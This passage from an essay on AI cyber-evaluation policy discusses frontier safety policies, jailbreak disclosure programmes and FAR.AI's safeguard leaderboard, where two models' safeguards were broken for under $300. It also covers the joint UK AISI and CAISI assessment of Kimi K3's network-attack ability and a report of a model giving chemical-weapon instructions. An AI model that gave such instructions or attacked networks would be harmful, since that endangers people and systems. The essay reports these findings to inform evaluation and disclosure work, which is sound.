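Independent researchers have already set one standard without the power to enforce it. METR, a non-profit, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, and a developer piloted the first one that September, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The governments at Seoul then built their commitments around a similar idea. By November 2025, at least 12 companies had a frontier safety policy, more than double the number at the start of that year, according to the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

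METR (2025) later wrote a template that any company can copy, drawn mainly from the EU Code, and warned that following it would not necessarily reduce risks to an acceptable level. It is encouraging that METR persuaded companies to write down thresholds, but the companies still set them at different levels.

Academics can standardise a test by building one that other people want to use. OpenAI, Anthropic and government institutes have all reported ExploitBench scores, although no authority told them to. The main security conferences could standardise reporting by requiring a completed checklist with every paper on AI hacking. Researchers would then soon get used to stating the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. A conference can't make a company submit a paper, but company researchers who want to publish there would have to follow the same rules.

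Access is the main limit on independent work. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests unreleased models for several developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) report in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to the findings but dispute their severity, set their own deadlines for repairs and don't promise to act. Researchers without such contacts do worse. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reward programmes for jailbreaks involving biological and similar weapons require a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's agreement covers even problems it has already fixed.

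Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can submit a finding without a confidentiality agreement, report it to other affected companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure after the government's intervention. If they are right, independent testers get good terms when the developer needs their approval, which is a weak basis for a standard.

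Testers have more freedom with products already on sale. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI ran the same tests on the safeguards of four models. It broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for less than $300 each, but failed to break those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI published the ranking with a proposed minimum standard, consisting only of protections that other developers already use. This is a clever approach because no company can object that the standard is impossible to meet. But the tests take place after release, and a threshold should be applied before then.

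Firms such as Irregular have more access and, because they study real incidents, a better idea of how attackers work. They also move fast. Axios reported that Irregular released another cyber benchmark in late June 2026, while Wiz and Vals AI were developing their own. But the developers whose models they test are also their customers. There is no sign that Irregular hides bad news, since it has published results that were awkward for OpenAI, including the zero-days GPT-6 Astra found. A less scrupulous firm could still win business by offering an easier cyber range, and a firm that wrote the common standard would have a reason to make it fit its own products.

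Developers could pay into a common fund, and a government institute could choose which firm tests which model. The firm would then lose nothing by giving a developer a bad result. It could still keep its test items private. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* secret but publishes its methods and all the results for each model.

But the pool of experts is small. The Chinese account of the Authority's plans lists METR's founder, Beth Barnes, among possible scientific advisers, although the working group hadn't approached everyone on the list. METR is one of the few organisations that investigate developers' incidents. If Barnes became an adviser, METR could be auditing companies against rules that its founder had helped write.

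### Two governments test Kimi K3

The best working example of a shared method comes from UK AISI and CAISI. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to let anyone download it by 27 July. CAISI (2026) published the two institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3's cyber abilities on 23 July and updated it in August.

The institutes used ExploitBench and AISI's range "The Last Ones". They compared Kimi K3 with leading American models and with GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable openly available model for cyber work in June. They switched off the American models' outer safeguards so that refusals wouldn't hide what the models could do. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attacks.

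On ExploitBench, which gives credit for partial progress, Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. The top level requires running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 did not reach it on any of the 41 flaws, while the strongest models reached it on an average of 20. Kimi K3 would therefore be about a third of the way up the scale if a threshold were based on the overall score, but at zero if it were based on finished exploits.

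On the range, Kimi K3 got to step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models in earlier tests had done so in six and seven. With only ten attempts each, a gap between one success and six would arise about 6 per cent of the time even if the models were equally good. The average number of steps is therefore better evidence that Kimi K3 was behind.

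The institutes also placed the models on a common scale, using a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. The method estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability at the same time. An extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 91 per cent. Kimi K3's position was less certain than the others' because it depended on ExploitBench alone. The way the model was hosted had limited the tests the institutes could run.

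The two institutes published the scores, the token limit, the number of attempts on the range and how the range was easier than a real network. They did not describe the harness, so another evaluator could learn a lot from the assessment but couldn't repeat it exactly.

The two institutes did all this within a week of the model's release, much faster than NIST has moved on AI 800-1, partly because they didn't need to agree on a threshold. According to the assessment, Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself. Readers are left to decide whether that is too much risk. In any case, neither institute had the power to stop Moonshot from releasing the model.

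### Larger international bodies

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science includes the British and American institutes. It has produced the July advice on automated tests and Canada's guidance on what evaluators should share, but its testing advice leaves out the long, tool-using tests that matter most for hacking. The two institutes are ahead of the Network on cyber evaluation, and two close allies can share a private cyber range much more easily than ten members can. The Network could adopt their method once they had described it fully, while the range itself stayed in Britain.

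The Network would be more independent than a single government, since no one country's trade policy would decide the result. But its members have very different levels of access to models, and China, where Moonshot is based, doesn't belong to it. It also can't punish anybody. In September, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of advanced AI, as Stan reported, but their call doesn't give an international body the right to test a model.

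Formal standards organisations such as ISO have the advantage that laws and contracts can refer to their documents, which can make a voluntary standard compulsory even though the organisation has no power of its own. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission have a standard for how organisations manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001, but they do not appear to have published one for offensive cyber evaluations. The MLCommons consortium has linked the results of its general jailbreak benchmark to the records and decisions that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, so that an auditor could use them. Somebody could do the same for a cyber benchmark.

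ISO works by consensus among national bodies, which usually takes years, while a cyber benchmark can become too easy in four months. Putting a test or a score into an ISO standard would therefore be a mistake. Definitions, record-keeping and the controls around a test environment would suit an ISO standard well because they change much more slowly.

### What software disclosure can teach

The security field mostly worked out its rules for reporting software flaws in practice before turning them into a formal standard. As Barton-Cooper and Gleave recount, the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute has taken in reports since 1988, worked with the affected companies on repairs and published advisories afterwards. Private groups such as the Zero Day Initiative later added their own deadlines. When ISO and the IEC published an international standard on disclosure,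 ISO/IEC 29147, in 2014, people had been trying the main ideas for 26 years and knew which ones worked.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar centre for jailbreaks. It would grade each report against a public standard, tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and let the researcher publish after a limited delay. They have some reason to want one, because in October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence that its model would give instructions for a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply. Researchers from several American universities took a first step in July 2026 by releasing FLARE-AI, a tool that passes reports about AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center, although developers can choose not to engage with it.

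This works fairly well for jailbreaks, because a developer can often block them, but much less well for a model's abilities. The institutes could tell Moonshot that Kimi K3 can take over a small network, but no patch would remove that ability from copies people had already downloaded.

Software researchers also had bargaining power that AI evaluators often lack. They could study a program they had bought and threaten to publish if its maker ignored them, which gave makers a reason to meet the deadlines. An evaluator testing an unreleased model needs the developer's permission to start, and may already have signed away the right to publish by the time there are results.

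Disclosure rules could also develop slowly because small differences between them did little harm. A maker that met its deadline had repaired the flaw, whether it had 90 days or 120. Differences between thresholds do more harm. If four developers hold back any model that takes over the payroll range in at least 40 per cent of attempts, and a fifth releases one that succeeds in 45 per cent, attackers will use the fifth developer's model.
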